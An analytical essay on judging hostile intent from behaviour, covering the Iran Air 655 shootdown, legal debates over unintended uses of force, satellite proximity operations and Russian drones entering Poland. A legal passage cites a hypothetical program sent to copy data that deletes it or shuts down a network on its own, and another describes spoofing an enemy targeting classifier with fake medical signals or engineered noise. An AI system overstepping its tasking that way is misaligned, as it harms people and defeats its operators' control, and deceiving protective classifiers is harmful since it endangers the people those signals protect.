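The published definitions do not list suspicious behaviors, but the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes some. American officers in the Persian Gulf were more suspicious of an aircraft if it headed straight for a ship, ignored radio challenges, came from a military airfield, strayed from the usual route or sent a military transponder code. When two Iranian gunboats turned toward American ships that were closing on them, the Americans took the turn as a sign of hostile intent and, with permission, opened fire. A survey boat turning at the end of a survey line could meet the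 same response.

### Iran Air Flight 655

An airliner took off nearby while the gunboat fight was still going on. By July 1988 the US Navy had spent more than a year escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, American commanders received revised rules stressing that they could respond before being shot at. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual Iranian attack around the July 4 weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield its air force shared with airliners.

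Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai on the morning of July 3, 27 minutes late. It flew toward the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was turning hard at 30 knots to aim a working gun at the boats. Seven minutes after takeoff, two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The investigators later compared what the crew remembered with the ship's data tapes.

| | What members of the crew believed | What the ship's systems recorded |
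|---|---|---|
| Identity | An Iranian F-14 | An aircraft matching a normal airliner's flight profile |
| Transponder | A military code, seen briefly on one display | Only the code that air traffic control had assigned |
| Altitude at firing | About 7,800 feet and falling, by one operator's account | More than 12,000 feet and rising |
| Speed at firing | About 445 knots, by the same account | About 380 knots |
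| Route | Turning off the airway to attack | Within the 20-mile-wide airway |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had pointed his receiver at Bandar Abbas and had to move its range setting by hand to follow the airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he attributed a signal from a plane on the ground to the airliner taking off. A sailor then checked the published flight schedule and wrongly reported that the flight wasn't listed, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

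The altitude error is harder to explain. One petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his display would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story rejects data that doesn't fit it. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but did not check it, and said of his subordinates, "I had no reason to doubt them." Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, but it is unclear whether they concluded this independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, their reports added little evidence.

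The crew had also been inclined from the start to assume that the aircraft was hostile. American directives in the Gulf labeled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". After the disaster, the regional commander, General Crist, ordered his staff to correct this. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the F-14 report had made a difference. He wrote that without it, the crew would still have had an unidentified aircraft that they assumed was hostile, and that the captain was entitled to suspect it until someone proved otherwise, which no one did. Crowe also thought it unlikely that the false report of a dive had been pivotal, though Crist thought it might have been.

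Calling the airliner an F-14 made the threshold for a response easier to reach. It made an attack seem more likely, and it made a mistake seem less harmful, because an F-14 carries only two people.

The captain had asked for permission to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he held off at that range because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. He decided to fire when it was about ten miles away and he believed he could not safely wait any longer. The first report that it was descending had come only 20 to 30 seconds earlier. In the extra minutes he waited, he received this false report and the aircraft remained silent on the radio.

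Eighteen miles away, the captain of the frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He cited the lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, past experience, and a course that would not bring it close to his ship. This is good evidence that the track could be read as harmless. But Sides was not in the aircraft's path, so its captain had less to lose by being wrong.

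The public also heard the mistaken account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounted that Crowe had at first announced that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. A government that demands an explanation from a rival may be relying on a similarly inaccurate first report.

### Harm that nobody intended

A captain can follow the rules of engagement and still put their state in breach of international law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force between states. A state harmed by a breach may claim reparations and take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make the other state stop. If the force amounts to an armed attack, the harmed state may use force in self-defense.

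Lawyers disagree about whether the UN Charter's ban on force covers unintended harm. *Drones Over Europe*, a 2026 Just Security analysis by Van Benthem and Schmitt, considers the question after a Russian drone, possibly knocked off course by Ukrainian defenses, hit an apartment building in Galați, Romania. It concludes that the law is unclear, though most of the clues they find point toward a requirement of intent. The Charter bans force "against" a state, which suggests that someone must have aimed it there. In a case about attacks on shipping in the Gulf, the International Court of Justice looked for evidence that missiles and mines were meant for American vessels in particular. That case concerned armed attacks, however, and the test for a use of force may differ.

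Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that intent is irrelevant. He acknowledges that most scholars of the subject disagree with him, and sorts their requirement into three versions, which give different answers when something goes wrong:

| What the ban requires | Drone hits the wrong target in the intended country | Drone hits a third country | Surveillance drone crashes and kills people |
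|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to hit that target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Intent to use force against that country | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Intent to use force at all | Breach | Breach | No breach |
| No intent, only foreseeable harm (Buchan) | Breach if foreseeable | Breach if foreseeable | Breach if foreseeable |

An honest mistake thus excuses a state under some readings and not others. The crew of the Vincennes meant to hit an Iranian aircraft and did, so the mistake would not have excused the United States even under a reading that requires intent to target a particular country. Whether a mistaken belief in an attack makes such a shot lawful self-defense is a separate question. Iran told the International Court of Justice that the ship had fired deliberately, and that even a mistake would have been grossly negligent and just as unlawful. The case ended in a settlement.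 According to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, the United States paid $61.8 million without admitting liability.

Both sides in this dispute appeal to what governments have said and done, but the record provides little evidence. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China called it a blatant violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". China did not specifically invoke the ban on force, but Buchan thinks it had the ban in mind. When van Benthem and Schmitt wrote, no state had accused Russia of breaching the ban at Galați, but they note that governments may keep quiet to avoid escalation.

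The two analyses even disagree about a sentence in Australia's position on cyber operations, which counts their "intended or reasonably expected" consequences. Van Benthem and Schmitt think this wording might mean that recklessness or negligence is enough. Buchan treats it as a test of causation, asking whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm. Unlike a negligence standard, Buchan's test holds a state responsible for harm it should have foreseen even if it took every reasonable precaution.

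Buchan applies the test to machines as follows. If a state's surveillance drone crashes abroad in a storm, the state is responsible for the damage if the storm was forecast, but not if it was a freak event. When hackers seize a drone and attack someone with it, the state that launched it is responsible if it should have known the drone was vulnerable. A state that jams a drone can also be responsible if it should have expected the drone to crash.

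Arguing that nobody ordered the action is a weak defense under this approach. A state answers for what its armed forces do even when they exceed their authority, so launching the system already links the state to the result. Buchan gives the example of a program that is sent to copy another country's data but deletes the data or shuts down the network on its own. He would hold the state responsible unless it had been reasonably confident about how the program would behave, because otherwise a state could escape responsibility by knowing too little about its own software.

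A state that uses unpredictable software can foresee that something will go wrong, but not which particular accident will happen. If foreseeing the general risk is enough to make the state responsible, a state with poorly tested software is responsible for almost everything the software does. That is close to the strict liability Buchan says he wants to avoid. Van Benthem and Schmitt have a similar worry about drones. They doubt that every Russian launch should count as force against Ukraine's neighbors just because Russia knows that Ukrainian jamming sends some of its drones into those countries. They favor caution about extending the ban on force, and add that other rules can still make Russia liable for the damage.

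Buchan's approach appeals to observers mainly because it does not require proof of what another government wanted. The observer would still need to know who launched the system and what a reasonable state in that position would have foreseen, which may depend on test records that only the maker or operator has.

### Pretending to be protected

In war, an attacker may disguise its purpose. A boat that heads for a pier before turning toward a warship is using a ruse, which the law generally permits. It forbids perfidy, which means inviting an enemy's trust in a legal protection in order to betray it. Article 37 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way, for example by pretending to surrender or misusing the red cross. (The United States and Israel are not parties to that treaty and dispute how far the prohibition extends.)

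The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by White, Kwik and Velenczei, describes a hypothetical column of uncrewed vehicles broadcasting the codes of a medical convoy. An enemy surveillance program classifies them as medical and recommends holding fire, and a second program, which controls the weapons, accepts the recommendation. The vehicles then release armed drones that kill soldiers. No person is deceived before the attack, and Article 37 refers to an adversary's "confidence" and what he is led to "believe". Read literally, this wording could exclude a program that only calculates a classification.

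White and colleagues argue that the prohibition on perfidy should still apply when the deceived party is a program. The prohibition is meant to keep signals of protection reliable, so it should cover a case in which the program held fire because of the signal, as the law required. They limit perfidy to deception that people designed or directed in bad faith and that leads to human casualties. Under their definition, vehicles that used the same trick to destroy an unoccupied battery would not have committed perfidy.

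The argument from purpose is strong. A program that reliably spares ambulances is easy to exploit, and if exploiting it were lawful, its owners would have reason to make it more likely to ignore medical signals. Once attackers send a medical code as often as ambulances do, the code no longer protects anyone. This could happen quickly with software, because an army can copy a trick that works once to its entire fleet.

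The hardest cases involve no recognizable signal. An attacker might broadcast noise that sounds random to a person but makes the enemy's classifier report a medical convoy. White and colleagues would treat this like a false red cross if the attacker engineered the noise for that purpose. That purpose is hard to prove because a state can say that its system found the noise by chance during training and that nobody knew what it did. Testing that claim would probably require access to the system and its design history, and the victim is unlikely to have either.

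## Satellites that approach other satellites

When another satellite approaches theirs, a company or air force has almost none of the options a captain has with an unfamiliar boat, such as hailing it, seeing how low it sits in the water, or later hauling it out and opening it. The approaching satellite may be 36,000 kilometers from the nearest telescope, and coming close breaks no specific rule. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to act with "due regard" to one another but leaves them to decide what that means.

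Engineers call these approaches rendezvous and proximity operations (RPO). A rendezvous is a planned series of maneuvers that brings two objects together, and proximity operations keep a spacecraft near another object for as long as the task takes. American, Russian and Chinese satellites regularly approach other countries' satellites without coordinating first, according to *RPO Activities* (Samson, 2026), a paper for the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security.

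### From matching orbits to docking

A visit starts with the orbital plane, the imaginary flat disc on which a satellite circles the Earth. Two angles fix it, one for how steeply the disc tilts against the equator and one for the direction in which the tilt faces. If both angles agree, two satellites are coplanar. Turning the plane is expensive, because the satellite has to redirect its whole orbital speed v. For a turn through an angle θ, the engine has to supply a change in velocity of

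$$\Delta v = 2v\sin(\theta/2)$$

In low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometers up, satellites travel at about 7.6 kilometers per second, so turning by one degree requires a velocity change of about 130 meters per second.

A satellite needs very little fuel to approach another in the same orbital plane. A satellite in a slightly lower orbit circles the Earth in less time, and it gains about 9.4 kilometers (3π) per orbit for every kilometer of difference in height. A satellite 100 kilometers behind its target can drop by one kilometer, catch up in about 17 hours and climb back, with a total change in speed of roughly one meter per second. If it first had to turn its orbital plane by one degree to match the target's, that turn used more than 99 percent of the fuel for the two maneuvers combined.

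Distance alone is therefore a poor measure of threat. Samson writes that the fuel an approaching satellite needs is often a better one. Clayton Swope, a space analyst and former CIA employee, made a similar point at a CSIS panel discussion, *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026). He thinks coplanarity is becoming the warning sign to watch for in low orbit, since an ordinary imaging or broadband satellite has no reason to share a plane with an unrelated satellite. Matching planes is good evidence of interest in a particular satellite, but weaker evidence of an attack. It lets a satellite stay near its target, whereas ramming can be done from a crossing orbit at several kilometers per second.

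Once close, the approaching satellite holds station with small thruster burns, inspects the target from several angles and, if the task requires it, docks. Samson lists its possible purposes: to photograph the target, listen to its signals, jam them, block its sensors, release an object slowly or at high speed, grab the target, or test whether the maneuver works. Nearly all of these start the same way, so an observer can watch for days or years without seeing anything that distinguishes one purpose from another. A craft sent to refuel the target and one sent to sabotage it both have to match its motion and find a place to grip, and their behavior differs only at contact or afterward.

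The last few meters of an approach have to run without a human pilot. Durrett's *Closer to the Action* describes a robotic repair payload that DARPA developed for satellites in high orbit. The spacecraft stops a couple of meters from its client, and an arm then reaches for a ring on the client's body under automatic control. If the client starts to move, the arm withdraws and the spacecraft backs away without any command from the ground. Gordon Roesler, the program's former manager, explains that this is automated because signals take time, links drop out, and operators get confused or can't see which way out is safe. He adds that the payload contains no AI, because AI's outputs would be too unpredictable that close to another satellite. A sudden movement at close range may therefore not reflect a decision anyone made that day.

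The target satellite's owner may also use automation. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space*, consider a satellite that trails another country's national security satellite for a long time, "intentions questionable", and then begins to close the gap. Software could estimate how much time is left and propose a response. They warn that it could also misclassify the approach or leave people less time to decide.

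### What observers can and cannot measure

Radars and telescopes record where a satellite is, and repeated measurements reveal its orbit and any burn that changes it. NZDF's *OIA 2026 5654 JCO information*, a release of tracking notices by New Zealand's defense force, includes a typical example. On February 16, trackers saw a possible maneuver by an object they took to be Iran's Jam-e Jam 1. The object was above longitude 105.84 degrees east and had apparently switched from drifting east at one degree a day to drifting west at 1.7. The notice gave its destination as 34 degrees east, about three weeks away. At 1.7 degrees a day the trip would take six weeks, so anyone who believed the schedule should have expected another burn and could check the next maneuver against it.

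Most public data come in a decades-old format, two lines of numbers per object, used to predict a satellite's path on the assumption that it won't maneuver. Samson told the CSIS panel that this matters more now, with more than 15,000 active satellites, than it did when there were a thousand. An observer who relies on these data may notice a burn only after the satellite is not where they predicted.

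A camera in orbit also needs the sun behind it. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, describes an encounter in January 2022 in which a Chinese satellite braked sharply and an American surveillance satellite overshot it. The American satellite tried to take pictures, but it was now facing the sun and glare spoiled them, while the Chinese satellite had the good angle. Trackers can calculate these angles afterwards and judge whether an approaching satellite was well placed for photography, though an attacker that steers by camera would presumably want the same light.

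Antennas can pick up an approaching satellite's transmissions, and the target's owner will probably notice jamming. Eavesdropping is harder to detect because it emits no signal. RUSI's *Checkmate?* points out that outsiders often cannot tell what a satellite carries unless equipment is visible on its surface.

Air typically blurs a telescope's image by about an arcsecond, which covers some 170 meters at a distance of 36,000 kilometers. Two satellites closer together than that merge into a single point of light, just when observers most need to tell them apart. "You don't know what's going on," Roesler told Durrett. A docking, or an attack with a robotic arm, would take place entirely within that distance.

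### American inspectors

The United States has operated inspector satellites in geostationary orbit since 2014, under a program called GSSAP that the US Space Force now runs. Satellites in this orbit stay above the same point on the equator, which makes the orbit valuable for communications and early warning. Samson and Brett (2025), in *U.S. Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet*, count more than 20 close approaches by these inspectors, some to within 10 to 15 kilometers. The United States often approached Chinese satellites without coordinating beforehand. Samson and Brett found no evidence that it had used a close approach to damage or disable anything.

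U.S. satellites continued to approach Chinese satellites in 2025. China in Space's *U.S. Spy Satellites Buzz Chinese Spacecraft* cites data from COMSPOC, an American tracking firm, which predicted that the inspector USA 271 would pass about 33 kilometers from China's TJS-15 on April 8, 2025. Three weeks later, USA 324 visited TJS-16 and TJS-17, which COMSPOC described as "checking out" the newly arrived satellites.

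The United States says the inspectors monitor activity in this orbit, and the record is consistent with that. According to Air University's *China Can Track GSSAP* (2024), Chinese institutes did their own tracking. They logged the inspectors' orbits over several years and calculated the sun angles during approaches to Chinese satellites. Some of their data came from Space-Track.org, the US Space Force's public catalog.

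Samson warned the CSIS panel that the public record is biased because much of it comes from American companies, which are "delighted" to discuss Russian and Chinese maneuvers but say little about American ones. An analyst who counts published approaches to decide what is normal will therefore overestimate how unusual the Russian and Chinese ones are.

### Russian formations and shadows

Russia launched Kosmos 2581, 2582 and 2583 in February 2025 and has used them to practice close approaches ever since. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports approaches of under one kilometer and warns that Russia could use the technique to threaten American satellites or spy on them. Newswav's *Whatever Russia Is Testing, It's Sophisticated* cites COMSPOC data that put Kosmos 2581 and 2583 about three meters apart on April 28, 2026, at an altitude of 585 kilometers and with almost no relative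 speed. Kosmos 2583 had fired its thrusters several times to hold the formation. Because both satellites were Russian, the exercise is evidence of skill but doesn't show how Russia intends to use it.

Other Russian satellites orbit in the same planes as American spy satellites. In July 2025, Kosmos 2558 and an object it had released were on course to pass 49 and 81 kilometers from USA 326, according to predictions quoted in Behind the Black's *Two Russian satellites are maneuvering toward an American military satellite*. Kosmos 2588 appeared to be following USA 338. In Breaking Defense's *Russia's new Cosmos satellite orbiting near US sat piques ASAT fears* (2025), the satellite tracker Marco Langbroek said that such satellites stay in their targets' planes for two years or more, and asked what could be left to inspect after that. He strongly suspects that they are "sleeping interceptors",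 to be activated when needed.

Langbroek's argument works against one alternative, that the satellite was there to photograph the other one, because that doesn't take two years. But a spy satellite's activities change over time, so an operator who wants to know when it maneuvers or transmits has good reason to keep another satellite nearby. Two years in the same plane therefore fits long-term surveillance about as well as it fits an interceptor.

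The best public evidence for a weapon comes from July 15, 2020, when a small object separated from Kosmos 2543 at between 140 and 186 meters per second, according to The Space Review. The American and British space commands both called on Russia to stop such tests. Releasing a camera or a small inspector requires far less speed, so the release looked different from an inspection, and observers learned more from its speed than from months of shadowing.

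Official and independent readings still differ. The Space Force counts "probable" prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons in five years from 2017 to 2025 and notes that the four most recent flew in orbits matching those of American national security satellites. Samson (2026), in *Russian Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet*, concludes that Russia's close approaches look mainly like intelligence gathering, with no confirmed deployment of weapons. The Space Force may know things it can't publish, but it also has a budget to defend. Russia has acknowledged most of the missions but explained few of them, so its statements support neither reading.

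In the clearest case of deliberate targeting, four Russian military satellites launched in April 2026, Kosmos 2610 to 2613, moved in May into the same orbital plane as ICEYE-X36, a Finnish commercial radar satellite whose services Ukrainians had bought through a public fundraiser. RUSI considers it most likely that Russia wants to intercept or jam the satellite's data. Intimidation alone seems too little reason to use so much fuel, which determines how long a satellite can work. Destroying ICEYE-X36 would be unprecedented, since all destructive tests so far have hit the tester's own satellites. Photographing it would be pointless, because its capabilities are public.

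This is careful reasoning by elimination, but the point about fuel is weaker than it looks, because a threat that uses more fuel is also more convincing. RUSI thinks Russia meant to show Ukraine's supporters that their satellites aren't safe. Russia had told international regulators in 2025 that it regarded European satellites aiding Ukraine's military as "legitimate targets". Hostile intent was therefore likely even before the satellites moved, and much more likely than when an American inspection satellite passes a Chinese one in peacetime.

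The satellite's operator also has to consider fuel when deciding whether to move it. ICEYE-X36 weighs less than 100 kilograms, so it probably can't carry much. Moving would use some of that fuel and shift the satellite's coverage of Ukraine, which may be what Russia hoped for. The satellite appears to have stayed where it was.

Russia has also reached geostationary orbit with a satellite that worries the Space Force. Launched in June 2025 into an unusual high orbit, Kosmos 2589 passed near many American and allied satellites, released an unidentified object and repeatedly approached it. By October 29, 2026, according to Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2589*, the satellite was orbiting at an altitude of 35,765 to 35,817 kilometers, tilted only 0.3 degrees to the equator. Observers can't treat a shared orbital plane as a warning there, because nearly everything in geostationary orbit lies in almost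 the same plane. A satellite can start drifting along that orbit at one degree a day and later stop, with a total velocity change of about six meters per second, so it can reach any other satellite there within six months.

A satellite in geostationary orbit stands out if it moves at all. Kari Bingen of CSIS told the panel about a study by her former colleague Madeleine Chang, who followed China's satellites there over ten years. About 85 percent stayed in place. Some of the rest drifted continuously, which suggests a patrol. Others parked beside one satellite for a while and then moved on to the next, as Russia's Luch satellites do. Parking this way suggests an interest in particular satellites, perhaps in their signals.

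### Shijian-21 and Shijian-25

In China's best-known satellite approach, two of its own satellites, Shijian-21 and Shijian-25, made contact. According to Hope (2025), in *Dual-Use Shijian Satellite Program Ramps up in 2025*, state media described Shijian-21, launched in 2021, as a test of ways to deal with space debris, and Shijian-25, launched in January 2025, as a test of refueling and life extension. Shijian-21 had already done what China said it would in January 2022, when it docked with a dead navigation satellite and towed it to a higher orbit, clear of other satellites.

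*Chinese spacecraft testing maneuvers of convergence in geostationary orbit* reported that the two Chinese satellites came within a kilometer of each other on June 13, 2025, by COMSPOC's measurements. Two American inspection satellites, USA 270 and USA 271, were positioned on either side. *China is preparing for the first ever refueling of a satellite* explains that these positions gave them favorable light for watching. Slingshot Aerospace, another tracking company, could not tell from the ground whether the Chinese satellites had docked and called its data "inconclusive", according to AIAA's *Sat Tracking Firms Say Chinese Satellite Appears to be Trying First-ever On-orbit*.

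Shijian-21 and Shijian-25 met again at the end of the month. China in Space's *Shijian-25 Is Likely Refueling Shijian-21* cites COMSPOC's finding that the two had become optically indistinguishable by July 2. They appeared as a single dot in telescopes for months. China in Space's *China Appears to Have Refueled a Geostationary Satellite in World-Leading Test* reports that the dot changed orbit in August and became two satellites again on November 25. The article puts the docking in late July, several weeks after the two dots merged.

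The August burn is strong evidence of docking, since two separate satellites are unlikely to make the same large maneuver while staying too close together for observers to tell them apart. Samson told the CSIS panel that the burn used about six years' worth of fuel, which she called anomalous. Evidence that fuel changed hands is more indirect. In January 2026 both satellites maneuvered as they drifted apart, and China in Space's *Shijian-25 and Shijian-21 Are Going Their Separate Ways in Geostationary Space* considers it safe to assume that Shijian-21 had received fuel. It probably had, but its later burns can't prove it because outsiders didn't know how much fuel it had left beforehand. Hope also cites a report that Shijian-25 gave 142 kilograms of fuel to a different satellite, one of China's Beidou navigation craft. Samson and Brett (2026), in *The Counterspace Surge*, note that China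 has said nothing publicly about what happened.

American officials consider the program dual-use. Militarnyi's *China May Be Attempting First In-Orbit Satellite Refueling* repeats one official's statement to Breaking Defense that Shijian satellites are "marketed as peaceful" but could be adapted for jamming or anti-satellite missions. The satellites could be adapted this way, and so could the American payload with two robotic arms that Roesler helped develop. The United States also transferred fluid between two of its own spacecraft in 2007. Samson's *Chinese Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* (2026) finds no strong public evidence linking China's close approaches to weapons tests.

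The vocabulary used to describe these maneuvers has made their intent harder to read. After five Chinese satellites maneuvered around one another in low orbit in 2024, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force said they were practicing "dogfighting in space", according to TechSpot's *Space Force official warns China practicing satellite dogfighting*. Samson objects that satellites circling each other don't move like fighter planes, and that the word implies a warlike purpose nobody has established.

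### Notice, distances and shared tracking

Samson would like governments to notify each other before a close approach and to agree on which kinds they find threatening, somewhat as navies did for encounters at sea during the Cold War. Allies already coordinate approaches, as Britain and France each did with the United States in 2025. Between rivals, notice would at least remove surprise and make an unannounced approach more suspicious. But an attacker can also give notice, and a state that secretly shadows a spy satellite will not want to announce it.

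The Shijian satellites are a fair test of how much observers can learn from stated purposes, because China's statements came true. Shijian-21 removed debris, and Shijian-25 very probably refueled another satellite. American officials reasonably remained suspicious, because a satellite that can tow a dead spacecraft can also tow a working one. Even when a statement about one mission is true, observers can infer little from it about the next mission.

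Keep-out zones, areas that a spacecraft may not enter without permission, work well in civilian spaceflight. Craft bound for the International Space Station need clearance before they come within 200 meters of it. The *RPOD Report* (2023) compares similar schemes from the European Space Agency and CONFERS, an industry group for satellite servicing. Both schemes divide an approach into zones and phases. These rules work only if the operator of the craft being approached expects the visit.

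It is hard to choose a size for the zone around an unwilling host. If states agreed on 50 kilometers, an object released at the speeds trackers measured in 2020 would cover that distance in roughly five minutes, so the zone would give little warning of that kind of attack. A zone that size would also have forbidden USA 271's pass by TJS-15 and the closest American inspections. In low orbit, unrelated satellites would repeatedly cross the boundary because their paths intersect. Samson argues more generally that limits that work in other domains don't automatically carry over to space, because of how orbits behave.

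A rule could instead cover the deliberate steps needed to approach another state's satellite, such as matching its orbital plane in low orbit and staying there. Such a rule would have applied to the four satellites near ICEYE-X36 while they were still maneuvering. It would also have to cover launches directly into a matching plane, or states would use them to avoid the rule. In geostationary orbit it would need a different trigger, perhaps placing a satellite beside a foreign one without notice.

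Any such rule needs tracking that both sides trust. With better shared data, observers would detect engine burns sooner and settle disputes about who approached whom, and contributions from more countries would correct the overreliance on American sources. But observers still could not tell apart two satellites within the 170-meter tracking error. Doing so requires sending an inspection satellite, which would itself be approaching uninvited.

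### Judging behavior instead of purpose

*Navigating Duality in Space* (McClintock, Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in June 2026, advises governments and companies to assume that every space system is dual use instead of sorting satellites into peaceful and military ones. It recommends basing rules on observable behavior and effects. Intent, the user's identity and the technical design could also count when someone can definitively establish them. The researchers based this advice on a baseline study and three workshops, in which they found no universally accepted definition of "dual use" in space.

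The recommended rule against staying beside a foreign satellite without notice has several advantages. It can be enforced from tracking data, regardless of the operator's intent, and without deciding whether a robotic arm is a weapon. It also treats American, Russian and Chinese satellites alike.

The operator still has to decide what to do before there is any effect to judge. Observers could plainly see how the satellites near ICEYE-X36 behaved, and RUSI described no damage or interference. Whether the operator should use fuel to move, and whether Ukraine should prepare to lose the images, depends on what Russia intends to do next. Observers can use a framework based on behavior to conclude that Russia acted irresponsibly and to justify a protest, but not to tell whether the next maneuver will be an attack, so RUSI had to go through the motives one by one.

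McClintock and colleagues could reply that nobody else can say so either, and that a rule that keeps approaching satellites farther away gives operators more time. This seems to me a sound defense of the rule, but in making it they would concede that observers can still only estimate a satellite's purpose.

In 2024, a UN group of governmental experts had similarly suggested that verifying dual-use systems might mean monitoring how states use them, giving priority to the riskiest activities. Samson suggests starting with maneuvers around militarily sensitive satellites in geostationary orbit.

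When McClintock and colleagues published their report in June 2026, no international norms specifically addressed the risks of dual-use satellites. Agreeing on binding or even voluntary rules will take time. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space has a four-year mandate that runs to 2028. In July 2025 its members agreed to work on two tracks, one for possible legal obligations and one for voluntary norms. Their timetable scheduled discussion of close approaches for July 2026 and again for the end of 2027.

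## Drones that cross borders

A drone that crosses a border usually comes down within hours, and the country where it lands can collect the wreckage. European governments in 2025 and 2026 therefore had much more to examine than the owner of a satellite has when another spacecraft follows it. They could look for warheads, open the electronics and trace flight paths back to launch sites. They still had trouble establishing whether Russia had sent a given drone across the border deliberately or it had gone off course on the way to Ukraine.

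### More than 30 drones over Poland

Drones crossed into Poland from about 11:30 p.m. on September 9, 2025, until around 6:30 the next morning, while Russia was attacking Ukraine from the air. Officials first counted 19 crossings, then 21. Prosecutors later counted more than 30 drones in 27 places, according to Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). They concluded from the flight paths that the drones had taken off from mobile launchers in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in occupied parts of Ukraine, and that several had flown over Belarus. One came down near Elbląg in the north, and another at Mniszków in central Poland, 300 kilometers from the Belarusian border. Allied jets shot down up to four of the drones.

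Governments disagreed about whether Russia had sent the drones into Poland on purpose. Poland told the UN Security Council that it knew this was no mistake. Russia's representative replied that the drones his country had used that night could not have reached Poland, because they could fly no more than 700 kilometers. He added that the Poles had found no warheads. Belarus said that jamming had thrown drones off course, and that it had shot some down and warned Poland and Lithuania about others. President Trump said it could have been a mistake. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, thought Russia had clearly launched the drones on purpose, but that whether it had aimed them at Poland was an open question.

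Rubio's framing is the most useful, since someone has to launch a drone. But Russia may also have sent the drones along routes close to the border, knowing that some would probably cross it and not caring, which falls between aiming at Poland and missing Ukraine.

Russia's argument about range fails if the prosecutors are right about the launch sites, because Mniszków is more than 750 kilometers from the nearest corner of the Bryansk region. The argument also fits badly with the account from Belarus, Russia's ally, which had warned Poland about drones that, according to Moscow, could not reach it.

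### What the wreckage could show

Many outside analysts inferred intent from the number of drones. Justin Bronk of RUSI and Justin Crump of the risk consultancy Sibylline told the BBC that an incursion on this scale was almost certainly deliberate. That reasoning is sound if each drone strays independently of the others. If Russia launched 400 drones in a night and each had a 1 percent chance of straying into Poland, four strays would be normal and 30 would essentially never happen.

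But drones in the same raid share software, maps and jammed airspace. If one jammer disrupts 60 of them, or a technician loads the same faulty file into a whole batch, a single mishap can produce 30 strays. The drones that entered Poland arrived over seven hours and fell in five provinces, which is harder to blame on one mishap, though jamming that lasted all night might explain it.

Fuel is evidence of how far a drone could go. A straight flight from the Bryansk region to Lviv, in western Ukraine, is about 600 kilometers, so the drone at Mniszków must have had more fuel than that trip required. The extra fuel is not very suspicious, because Russian drones often take roundabout routes to avoid air defenses. Some of the drones fell when they ran out of fuel, which could happen whether a drone had lost its way or its operator wanted to see how far it would get.

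Reports about whether the drones carried explosives changed over the following year. A day after the incursion, Polskie Radio's *Polish prosecutors* (2025) reported that at least three of the drones were Gerberas, cheap Russian decoys meant to overload air defenses, that others were made of polystyrene, and that none carried explosives. In November, Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz said that several had carried explosives, according to United24 Media's *Absolutely Real Threat* (2025). A year after the first report, Rzeczpospolita wrote that most had been unarmed. The payloads, if any, of the drones that the jets shot down remain secret.

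Russia said in its defense that the drones carried no warheads. That makes an attack on Polish targets less likely, but it is consistent with either a test of Polish air defenses or an accident. Decoys are an obvious choice for testing which radars switch on and how many missiles the other side fires, but Russia also mixes them into its ordinary raids on Ukraine, so a drone that strayed by accident could be unarmed too. An unarmed Gerbera in a Polish field is about equally likely under both explanations, so it barely helps to choose between them.

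Defense Express, a Ukrainian military news site, tried to infer the drones' purpose from where they fell. Five of them lay along a line between Biała Podlaska and Parczew, an area with three major roads, and United24 Media's *What Were Russian Gerbera Drones Really Looking for in Poland* passed on the suggestion that they had been sent on reconnaissance. The crash sites are weak evidence for this, because a drone that falls when its fuel runs out may land far from anything it was sent to observe. The analysts also had only the wrecks found in the first days. Another drone, most likely from the same night, turned up in March 2026 at a mine 170 kilometers west of Warsaw, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

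The SIM cards seem to be the best public evidence that Russia planned the flights over Poland, though they may have another explanation. *SIM cards in downed drones expose Russia's months-long plan to target Poland* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reports that Russian forces were testing drones with 4G modems and Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards as early as June 2025. Some of the September drones also had Polish cards. A modem lets a drone report its position, and perhaps receive new instructions, over ordinary mobile networks, and a drone sent over Poland would need a card that works there. But Polish cards can also roam on Ukrainian networks, and a Russian operator might prefer a foreign card because Ukraine would find it harder to block.

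### Waypoints and autonomy

A route stored in a drone's memory would be better evidence than any of this. Drones of the Gerbera and Geran families typically use satellite navigation to follow a list of coordinates that someone loads before launch. If the list in the Mniszków wreck included points in central Poland, jamming could not explain them, and investigators would have strong evidence that someone sent the drone there deliberately. If the list ended at Lviv, the drone probably strayed. An attacker could load a Lviv route and count on jamming near the border to divert the drone into Poland, but would have little control over where it went.

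Polish prosecutors have not released any waypoints. They have classified most of the file, so outsiders cannot tell whether they recovered any.

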